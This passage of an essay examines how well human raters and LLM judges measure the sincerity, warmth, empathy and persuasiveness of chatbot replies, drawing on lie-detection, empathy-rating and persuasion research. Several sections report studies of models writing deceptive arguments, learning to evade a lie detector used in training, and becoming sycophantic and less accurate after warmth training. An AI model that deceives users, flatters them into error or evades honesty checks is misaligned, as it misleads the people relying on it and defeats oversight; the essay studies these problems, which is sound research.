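The best classifier scored 79.2% when the researchers divided the speakers into three groups and tested it on each group in turn. This score is the average of its success rates on the two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 70.2% on the division of speakers used in an earlier competition. Baird and colleagues suggest that the acoustic signs of sincerity may depend on who is speaking.

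Sincerity scores may also depend on the script. *Automatic Estimation of Perceived Sincerity From Spoken Language* (Booth, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) breaks down the ratings of 655 of the recordings by sentence and style. "Sorry" on its own averaged below zero in all four styles, and readings with marked changes of pitch averaged below zero for every sentence. Slow readings of "It was never my intention to offend you" had the highest average, 0.33. A program could therefore predict the ratings better than chance by recognising the sentence and the speed. The paper's best system produced scores that correlated at 0.614 with the listeners' ratings of new speakers.

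A classifier that matched every label in the corpus would still measure only perceived sincerity, because the labels record which recordings these young listeners found more sincere than average. Baird and colleagues note that a person can give a convincing apology without feeling any moral responsibility. Booth and colleagues' title is accurate on this point, and so is *The INTERSPEECH 2016 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the competition and calls the target "perceived sincerity". The word "perceived" is easy to lose once the label in the data file is simply "sincere".

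The same competition included a deception task, for which Schuller and colleagues labelled answers by what the speakers had done, regardless of how they sounded. Some students took an exam key from a department's office and then lied about it to an animated interviewer, while others fetched a leaflet and told the truth. The baseline system scored 68.3%, lower than the best sincerity classifier, but its score measures how well it detected actual lying. Perceived sincerity is still worth measuring for some purposes, such as coaching actors or choosing a synthetic voice.

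### How well people and machines detect lies

A lie is an insincere assertion meant to deceive, so research on lie detection offers the best evidence of how much listeners can learn about a speaker's state of mind from what the speaker says. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged strangers without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the ability is real and about as large as a typical effect in social psychology. They also found that even honest people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed.

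*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. People associate seeming incompetent with lying (a correlation of 0.59), which would count against the writer of a clumsy letter. But if looking for the wrong signs were the whole explanation, software that can learn any pattern in the words should be far more accurate than people.

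Software detects lies more accurately than people do, but its accuracy is still limited. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 models that classify statements as true or deceptive from their text. Average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to equal numbers of truths and lies. Methods that rely on people coding statements by hand, for example by counting details, are about 70% accurate. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical models after adjusting for other differences between studies. Both explanations for human failure therefore seem partly right, since software finds signs that people miss, but only a limited number of them.

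The quality of the labels makes it hard to say where the limit on accuracy is. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could check. In about a quarter, the researchers inferred the truth from indirect evidence such as court decisions or other people's impressions. Fake reviews were the most common material. Newer language models may well exceed 75% accuracy, but a test with unverified labels couldn't establish that. Accuracy dropped by about five percentage points when researchers tested a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

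Even 74.4% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when lies are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are lies and that the detector is equally accurate on lies and truths. It would catch about 37 of the lies but also flag about 243 true statements, so about 87% of the statements it flagged would be true.

General-purpose language models that judge lies without special training can be much less accurate, and their bias changes with the setting. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about how people felt towards their friends. In another experiment, it correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because it labelled most statements as lies (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). It tended to judge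 people under interrogation as lying and people talking about friends as truthful. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) also describes language models that leaned heavily towards judging people truthful when the sample had a realistic proportion of lies. A model that grades sincerity could be biased in the same way, scoring equally sincere replies differently because one concerns a complaint and the other a bereavement.

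People may also give an automated verdict more weight than it deserves. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, unaided judges were right 46% of the time, which is no better than chance, and an algorithm was right 67% of the time. Unaided judges accused 19% of speakers of lying, while judges who chose to see the algorithm's prediction accused the speaker in 85% of the cases where it predicted a lie.

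### From expression to state

The main argument against sincerity scores doesn't depend on any of these percentages:

1. Sincerity is a relation between what a speaker expresses and the state the speaker is in.
2. The judge sees only the expression.
3. The same expression is compatible with different states.
4. So the judge's score cannot establish that the speaker is sincere.

Philosophers disagree about whether sincere words have to match what the speaker feels or only what he thinks he feels. A man may tell his sister that he has forgiven her, and believe it, though he still can't bear to be in a room with her. He is sincere only on the second view. Either way, his words have to match something about him, so the first premise still holds.

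Richard Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, objects to the usual picture of sincerity as a match between a speaker's words and state of mind. He argues that people who tell someone something not only reveal a belief but also offer themselves as a reason to believe it. If sincerity mattered only as a guide to what is in someone's mind, reading the mind directly would be just as good as conversation. In other kinds of speech, the speaker's belief hardly matters. A teacher who takes a student through a proof wants the steps to be convincing, and the student needn't care whether the teacher believes them. The same is true when a chatbot explains a proof, but it is much less plausible for a condolence, whose value to many people depends on somebody actually being sorry. The match remains part of sincerity on Moran's account, because telling works only if the listener assumes that the speaker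 believes what they say.

Judges usually see just the expression, but only because developers set them up that way. Developers could also give a judge the chatbot's earlier conversations, a log of what it did or measurements of its internal activity. Moran points out that people's beliefs show in how they act, often without any wish to communicate them. Conduct can even be a better guide than a statement, because a speaker can shape a statement to mislead, and an honest statement is only as reliable as the speaker's self-knowledge.

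The third premise is true, since a pension company's worker can say the same sentence with or without sympathy. The argument shows that the sentence can't prove sincerity, but it can still be evidence of it. For example, a lie detector that correctly classifies 74.4% of truths and 74.4% of lies is 2.9 times as likely to accept a true statement as a false one, so its verdict is evidence about the speaker.

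Researchers have to measure how much evidence a score provides by testing it on speakers whose states they know. High accuracy on a small or poorly labelled sample is not enough. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises a study that trained a lie detector on video and sensor data from four people and took its high accuracy as support for the idea that face and head movements reveal deception. Researchers have no cases in which they know whether a chatbot feels sorrow, so they can't measure how much evidence a score provides of it.

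A defender of sincerity scores might reply that people also need more than one sentence to judge sincerity, and look at what the speaker does next. Someone who apologises for denting a car and pays for the repair seems sorrier than someone who apologises equally well and then stops answering the phone. A friend who still rings a widow months after offering condolences probably meant them. Such conduct is good evidence because it takes money or effort, and few people keep giving either for long unless they care. It isn't conclusive, because people sometimes break promises they meant, and a parent or a lawyer can make someone keep an insincere one.

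This reply is right about people, but only part of it applies to chatbots. The same trained model can easily send ten thousand equally tender condolences, which shows only that it has a stable tendency to write them. Conduct is more informative when a reply promises or reports an action. If a chatbot with a calendar says it will remind someone about a funeral on Friday, it either sets the reminder or doesn't. If it says it has read a document, a log can show whether it opened the file. A judge that sees such records can assess a chatbot's promises and reports much better than one that sees only the wording, but there is no comparable record for an expression of sympathy such as "I'm so sorry".

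### What a language model could be sincere about

Whether a sincerity score can measure a language model's state depends on what states the model has. One view is that its condolences follow a pattern in human writing, with no belief, intention or feeling behind them. On this view, the model is neither sincere nor insincere. Trilling remarked that it makes no sense to ask whether Achilles was sincere, because he neither has nor lacks the quality. Trilling's reason was cultural, but the same description would fit a model without those states. A user could still be misled into thinking that someone cares, but any insincerity would belong to the company that chose the tone.

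A second view is that the model plays a character. The helpful assistant who is sorry about someone's father is like a character in a novel, who can be sincere within the story whether or not the novelist feels the same. This fits the fact that one model can write as a kind nurse and as a cruel landlord within a minute. It leaves open whether a score describes the character's sincerity or the model's. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses both distinctions to look for deception, with separate patterns in a model's internal activity for its knowledge and its adopted persona.

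The comparison with fiction doesn't remove the need to check whether the promises and claims of a chatbot's character are honest. No money changes hands when an actor promises on stage to pay a debt, but a real person may be relying on the chatbot to actually send an email that its character promised to send.

On a third view, a model can be sincere or insincere if its internal representations function as beliefs, intentions or feelings do in people. If a model represents a statement as false, relies on that representation elsewhere and still tells a user that the statement is true, its words fail to match its internal state much as a liar's do. Researchers can look for this mismatch without settling whether the model is conscious.

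In *Caught in the Act* (2025), models of different sizes wrote deceptive arguments, and simple classifiers learned to detect the deception from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate on larger models, which were also better at deceiving. The study then repeatedly removed the pattern that a classifier relied on and trained a new classifier on what was left. Detection soon became much harder in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but in larger models this took many rounds. The study found tens to hundreds of patterns related to deception, so a score based on just one of them could miss a good deal of deception.

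The models in that study wrote deceptively because the researchers had instructed them to, so their position was similar to that of the actors in the apology corpus. A classifier might detect that a model is following an instruction to argue for something false, but fail on a model that misleads users for some other reason. Using such a detector in training also risks teaching the model to evade it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training on a lie detector's verdict produced honesty in some conditions and evasion in others.

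Evidence about emotions is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reported that representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence the model's behavior, including how often it is sycophantic, but cautioned that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Research of this kind could eventually show that some condolences are sincere if sincere sorrow requires only a state that functions like sorrow, for instance by making the model attend to the loss and drop its cheerful tone. The same experiments wouldn't settle the question if sincerity requires felt sorrow.

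Honesty is easier to check because researchers can often find out independently what a model knows, for example by giving it a fact and later asking about it. They have no such check on whether it is sad. In the reply to the person whose father died on Tuesday, "I'm so sorry" expresses sorrow, while the offer to write a message together expresses a willingness to help, which the person can test by accepting it. A sincerity score of 8 out of 10 combines the two in one number.

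## Warmth and empathy as judges score them

Warmth should be easier to score than sincerity, because psychologists define it as an impression. According to the stereotype content model, a theory of how people judge each other, we first assess whether someone means to help or harm us (warmth) and then whether they are able to (competence). In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) apply this definition to chatbots, and call a model warm to the degree that its replies lead users to infer positive intent. Such a score does not describe the model's inner state. Human ratings, a doubtful criterion for sincerity, are therefore the right one for warmth, provided the raters resemble the people who will read the replies.

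Empathy is harder to score because it combines understanding a feeling, sharing it and acting on it. Suppose a man writes, "I didn't get the job. I'd been practising for weeks." A friend might understand that the wasted effort hurts more than the lost salary, feel some of the disappointment, and offer to go over the interview questions with him. These responses don't always occur together. A con artist, for example, can understand people very well and feel nothing for them. Oded and colleagues found that language models can be good at understanding people who tell emotional stories, and a judge can detect an offer of help. But the judge can't tell from the text whether the responder shares the feeling, for the same reason that it can't detect sincerity.

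Most researchers score empathic communication, meaning wording that tends to make people feel understood. Even in humans, such wording is a poor guide to what the speaker feels. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but systematically fail to express it.

Warmth also differs from politeness and from agreement. A tax office can demand money politely without seeming friendly, and a sister who says "Don't send that email, you'll regret it by Monday" is warm although she disagrees. Chatbots often blur warmth with agreement. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, the researcher Matthew Groh calls one result "over-validation", such as when a chatbot avoids a hard truth by telling someone they did everything right.

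### How well judges agree with experts

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) make the best case for automated scoring in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, and had them rated under four frameworks, which together divide empathic communication into 21 components, such as whether the supporter asked questions, gave unsolicited advice or turned the conversation to themselves. Three experts gave 3,150 ratings, three language models gave another 3,150, and crowdworkers gave 2,844.

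The study measures agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-point gap between ratings counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The median kappa across the 21 components was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. Gemini reached the experts' median of 0.58 on 15 components, and the crowdworkers reached it on one.

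These figures slightly flatter the model. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with each other one pair at a time, but compared Gemini with the median of all three experts, which is less noisy than any single expert's rating. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58 would agree with the average of the three at about

$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{(1+2\times 0.58)/3}}\approx 0.68$$

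By this estimate, Gemini was a little less reliable than another expert would have been. It was still much closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were, and it is now an old model.

The medians hide large differences between components:

| Component | Between experts | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
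| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Experts agree about whether a reply asks questions or gives advice, which is easy to see in the text. They agree much less about whether it shows understanding, which is closer to what most people mean by empathy. Gemini predicts the experts' median rating on these components fairly well, but that rating is a weak standard because the experts disagree.

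The low figure for dismissing emotions is more worrying, because a reward that misses dismissive replies won't discourage them. Such replies can look sympathetic. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each gave it a different label: validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions.

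Some of the components also overlap so much that they hardly count as separate measurements. The nine components of one framework include whether a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, the other components explain more than 90% of the variation in the experts' ratings. A developer who reports high scores on all of them may have measured one general impression several times. This would be much like the halo effect that Campbell and Fiske found in peers' ratings of schoolchildren.

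### Ranking models and grading replies

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They took 1,000 messages from people seeking mental-health support and gathered ten replies to each, one from a human and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies on seven attributes. The experts gave 70,000 ratings, and each LLM judge gave the same number.

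The judges ranked the nine models on empathy much as the experts did, with consistency between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. These figures are uncertain because there were only nine models to rank, and the 95% confidence intervals ranged from as low as 0.33 to as high as 0.96. The judges were more reliable on how much guidance and information a reply offered, but much less reliable on safety and relevance, where consistency was between 0.26 and 0.73.

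All four judges also scored empathy too high, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Inflation alone does little harm in training, because adding 0.7 to every reply's reward doesn't change which replies are above average. But the judges' average scores were between 4.57 and 4.78, which leaves little room to reward an excellent reply more than a good one.

A bigger problem for training is that the consistency figures describe averages. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before comparing judges with experts, which cancels most of the noise, but training on these scores requires a separate score for each reply. The study also reports the judges' squared errors, which imply that the judges typically differ from the experts by nearly 0.9 of a point, even after we subtract the part due to generosity. That is almost as large as the gap between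 the best and worst of the nine models, whose average empathy ratings from the experts were 4.60 and 3.62. So a judge can be quite good at ranking models by empathy but poor at ranking individual replies. Some of this error must come from the experts, since they are inconsistent too.

### Whether the person was helped

Badawi and colleagues generated the nine models' replies for 1,000 archived messages, so the people who wrote those messages never received the replies. The experts rated a reply's "helpfulness" by its capacity to reduce distress, which they had to estimate from the text. A judge that agrees with the experts has predicted their estimate, which could be wrong.

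Some ratings that Kumar and colleagues had from the people who received support suggest that experts can be quite wrong about how a reply feels. On six components of one framework, the experts' agreement with the recipients had a median of only 0.11. Crowdworkers, who had seemed unreliable when compared with experts, reached 0.33. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both give generous ratings out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. That may well explain the crowdworkers' advantage, but the experts' ratings still predict the recipients' poorly. Training a judge to imitate experts more closely may therefore not bring its scores any closer to the recipients' ratings.

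The frameworks differ on what helps. In the condolence from the first section, the chatbot tells the bereaved person that they don't have to ring everyone themselves. This would count as practical support under one framework but might be marked down as unsolicited advice under another. The bereaved person might be relieved, or might have wanted only to talk about their father, and a rater who sees just the text has to guess which.

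Recipients' ratings don't measure help either. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises experiments with 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. Validating replies changed people's judgements of responsibility and their intentions to repair things, and people preferred these replies. Someone who has quarrelled with her brother may feel well understood by a chatbot that takes her side, and be less likely to ring him.

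### Training five models to sound warm

If warmth is separate from agreement and accuracy, it should be possible to make a model warmer without making it agree more or become less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The study tests discriminant validity under training, where a score's independence from other qualities matters most.

They measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth, from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate whether a text sounds more like something a friend would say or something a stranger would say:

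$$\text{warmth}=\log\frac{P(\text{text with a friend, lover, mentor or idol as speaker})}{P(\text{text with a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator as speaker})}$$

A positive score means that the text is more probable with one of the warm speakers. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters. Four students who knew the project labelled 120 texts as warm or cold to validate the score. They agreed moderately well with one another, and the texts they called warm had higher scores on average.

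The SocioT score may measure intimacy more than good intent. It tends to be higher for text with personal pronouns and a positive tone, and lower for text with articles and long words. A stranger who tells a driver that her tyre is flat shows good intent without using intimate language. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested the score on pairs of replies that people had rated for empathy. The more empathetic reply scored higher only 31% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Empathy isn't the same as warmth, but a score that does worse than guessing on one is unlikely to be a good measure of the other. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't rely on SocioT alone in their *Nature* study. They also asked people to rate the models' replies, and the raters found the trained models warmer than the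 originals.

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 public conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its facts. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies. They never used the warmth score as a reward, but they used it to help decide when to stop training. The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

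The models answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o graded the answers, and human annotations were used to check its grading. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), most models will say that coughing can't prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might say it's fascinating that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

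The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In another version the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion.

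According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which seems hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43. When the question stands alone, the average increase is below 10 points on all four tests. The averages exceed 10 only when the user is sad or mistaken, and they then reach about 12, so the increases near 30 must come from particular combinations of model, test and added sentence. For a plain factual question, 7 points is the better estimate, which would take a model from 20 wrong answers in 100 to about 27. The upper end of the range shows how much warmth training can raise errors in the worst cases. Those cases matter because a companion chatbot is likely to talk with people who are distressed and have a mistaken idea about their health.

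### Could something other than warmth explain the errors?

Training on new data can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

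The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. This strengthens the comparison because any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewriting would probably appear in both sets.

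The researchers also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them. Errors often rose too, by as much as 14 points when the user stated a false belief, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than after training.

These checks make it hard to blame the errors on length or a general loss of ability, but they don't show which feature of the warm replies is responsible. GPT-4o had instructions to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", to reassure, and to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. The cold rewriting removed validation along with the other warm features. A model trained on the warm set may have learned that supportive friends don't contradict people, which it might not have learned from a set that included friendly corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the two sets may differ in more than warmth and suggest training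 on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

The study shows what happened to models as their warmth increased, but it doesn't show whether agreement itself raises a warmth score. Researchers could test this by scoring four replies to a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat: a warm correction, a warm agreement, a cold correction and a cold agreement. If the score had good discriminant validity, the two warm replies would get about the same mark. If the warm agreement scored higher, training on the score would reward sycophancy directly, whatever data the developer used.

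The study has other limits. It used only imitation and instructions, while large companies use more elaborate training that may balance warmth and accuracy better. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, are now several generations old. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that many developers of companion apps will keep using simple methods like those in the study. Large companies can have similar problems too, as when OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

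### The case that fine-tuning is to blame

Shi and colleagues published a rebuttal of the *Nature* study in October 2026. They argue that the study lacked an obvious control, which is to train models on the same kind of conversations without changing the replies. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions.

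Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. On trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, the average drop over the three models was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the models being trained on long conversations but tested mostly on single questions.

This is good evidence that some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from warmth actually comes from fine-tuning a small model on unsuitable data. That doesn't explain the *Nature* results for larger models, though, because the cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o were fine-tuned on the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy. For misconceptions and medicine, Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which give a model little opportunity to soften a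 correction, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write out their answers.

Their sycophancy test couldn't have shown much harm from warmth either, because Llama-8b already matched the user's stated opinion in about 96% of its answers before any training.

Another of their experiments suggests that warmth itself does some harm. They assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and trained the models either to be warm throughout or to match their tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm with people in distress. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth made all three models less honest, by 9 to 23 points. Matching the tone to the task made two of them less honest, by 6 and 8 points, and the third 20 points more honest. The dataset had no neutral version, so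 the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from warmth and how much from the firm replies to mistaken users. Still, the result fits the *Nature* study better than the rebuttal's title suggests.

### Attempts to get warmth without the errors

The same experiment is also one of the more hopeful attempts to avoid the trade-off. After uniformly warm training on the 4,803 examples, accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine fell by only 0.6 of a point on average. However, the examples came from the training portions of datasets much like the tests, and most developers of a companion chatbot wouldn't have such closely matched data for everything their users ask. The training also increased empathy much less than warm training on the larger set of conversations. On a five-point scale of empathy in counselling, the larger set had raised two of the models by 0.81 and 0.94, while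 the 4,803 examples raised two by 0.14 and 0.09 and lowered the third by 0.39.

Instructions to be warm have similar effects. Shi and colleagues told Llama-8b to put accuracy first and to be warm where appropriate, but never to agree with wrong claims. Compared with a plain instruction to be accurate and unemotional, this raised its counselling score from 3.47 to 3.78 and its accuracy on misconceptions from 74% to 80%. Telling it to be as warm as a closest friend raised the counselling score much further, to 4.67, but lowered accuracy on misconceptions to 58%. So this model could become somewhat warmer without losing accuracy, but it became less accurate when told to be much warmer. The same team's one trial of reinforcement learning on an empathy score raised empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty.

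*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that made every model tested both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a test of general knowledge. The paper suggests that ordinary warmth training harms safety when a model represents warmth and compliance in similar ways, because training that increases one then also increases the other. Safety here means refusing harmful requests, but the explanation could also apply to correcting a user's mistakes.

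Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for this kind of overlap between warmth and sycophancy. They steered Llama 2, a 2023 model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. To find the sycophancy pattern, they subtracted the model's average activity on non-sycophantic examples from its average on sycophantic ones, and they found a warmth pattern the same way. Without steering, the model scored 85% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering against the sycophancy pattern lowered sycophancy to 46%, but it also lowered warmth to 26.5%.

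Adding the warmth pattern at the same time brought warmth back only to 30%. Ogasawara and colleagues then adjusted the two patterns mathematically so that pushing the model along one would no longer move it along the other. This raised warmth to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%. The model kept more of its warmth as it became less sycophantic, but it was still much colder than when it started. Some of the remaining loss may come from how the researchers measured the two traits. Or people who were being warm may usually have agreed with each other in the model's training text.

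## Rated persuasiveness and actual change of mind

Unlike sincerity, persuasiveness has an outcome that researchers can observe. They can ask people how far they agree with a statement, give a random half of them an argument to read, and then ask everyone again. If the readers then average 58 out of 100 and the others 52, the argument raised its readers' agreement by about 6 points. The comparison group matters because answers also shift for other reasons, such as people thinking harder about a question the second time.

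Behaviour would be a better criterion than stated agreement, since a smoker can agree with a health warning and keep smoking, but it is often impractical to measure. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results within 317 studies and found that differences in effectiveness between kinds of message were very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Attitudes therefore seem to be a good guide to which of two messages works better, even if people change their opinions more readily than their habits.

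Actual persuasiveness is how much a message changes attitudes or behaviour, while perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive people or a model rate or predict it to be. If an LLM judge gives an argument 8 out of 10, that score measures perceived persuasiveness. Researchers have to test whether such scores also predict actual persuasiveness.

Neither rated persuasiveness nor actual change of mind shows how a message persuades. Dementaviciute and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which openly engages people's reasoning with arguments and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example through deception. A charity can tell a donor what £20 will buy, or it can invent a midnight deadline. If each approach brings in £20, both get the same persuasiveness score when the score is based on donations.

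### Whether ratings pick the more effective message

Health campaigns often choose between draft advertisements by asking members of the target audience how convincing they find each one. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the comparisons, which was not significantly different from chance.

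O'Keefe found that ratings identified the more effective message in 88 of 151 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 40, so the result is close to the usual threshold for significance. But across 35 studies, he found an average rank correlation of −0.05 between messages' ratings and their effects. Ratings may contain some information about which message works better, but probably not much.

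Experience in advertising doesn't seem to help people judge which advertisements are more effective. In a test with 96 matched pairs of print advertisements, people with some expertise picked the more effective one 55% of the time. When seventeen novices rated how closely each advertisement followed a set of evidence-based persuasion principles, their combined scores were higher for the more effective one in 75% of the pairs. This suggests that an LLM judge might also do better with a detailed rubric than with a request for an overall mark. However, effectiveness in advertising research often means that people remembered an advertisement, not that it changed their minds.

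Defenders of ratings cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), which pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people rated a message and their attitudes after seeing it. The paper concluded that ratings are valuable for choosing messages, but raised the possibility that they might be biased.

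O'Keefe replied that such correlations compare people, whereas a campaign has to compare messages. The two comparisons can give different results. In a made-up example, three people read argument A and three others read argument B. Each rates the argument out of 10, and researchers record how many points each reader's agreement rises.

| | Ratings | Average rating | Rises in agreement | Average rise |
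|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| Argument B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Across the six readers, ratings correlate with change of mind at 0.83, so readers who gave higher ratings mostly changed their minds more. But argument A has the higher average rating even though argument B changed its readers' minds more, so a campaign that chose by ratings would pick the less effective argument.

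People's ratings of a message's persuasiveness can also correlate with whether they later change when the message has no effect. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds it silly. If the first has quit six months later and the second hasn't, their ratings will have predicted who quit, even if the advertisement influenced neither of them.

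*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* relies on persuasiveness ratings and responds to critics of such ratings by citing a randomized trial of vaping-prevention advertisements. The trial assigned 1,514 American teenagers to watch either real campaign advertisements or neutral videos about vaping. The teenagers rated how much the videos put them off vaping on a five-point scale, and the campaign advertisements averaged 3.89, compared with 2.91 for the neutral videos. Three weeks later, the teenagers who had seen the campaign advertisements were also less open to vaping, scoring 2.18 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who had seen the neutral videos.

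This is good evidence that ratings can distinguish an advertisement from a video not meant to persuade, but campaigns seldom need to make that distinction. The trial also compared two kinds of real advertisement, one about damage to health and one about addiction. Teenagers rated the health advertisements higher (3.99 against 3.80), but their later openness to vaping did not differ significantly (2.16 against 2.21). Training a chatbot is more like this second comparison, because the reward is used to select among replies written for the same task.

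The wording of the question also matters. Teenagers' ratings of how much an advertisement discouraged them from vaping predicted their openness to vaping much better than their ratings of whether the advertisement was attention-grabbing or powerful. This is again a correlation between people, so teenagers who never much wanted to vape may have credited the advertisement for their lack of interest. Still, asking a judge how a reply would affect a particular reader is probably better than asking whether the reply is compelling.

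### Checking LLM judges against people

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument for it, and also had a model score the arguments as a possible replacement for human participants. The model's scores did not correlate well with the changes in people's agreement. The models of early 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so this result doesn't show that today's judges would fail, but it is a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

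Later results are better, though most concern perceived persuasiveness. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, automated methods that score arguments agree strongly with people, while the evidence is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge of which of two written justifications was more persuasive. It agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts (a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for an older judge). These figures are respectable for predicting what people find persuasive, but they don't show that the winning justifications changed more minds.

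### Nine tests and seven winners

If automated tests all measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Where a test required them, GPT-4.1 mini served as the target of persuasion and GPT-4o as the judge.

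The table lists each test and the correlation between its ranking of the models and their ranking by general capability. The researchers measured general capability with two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following.

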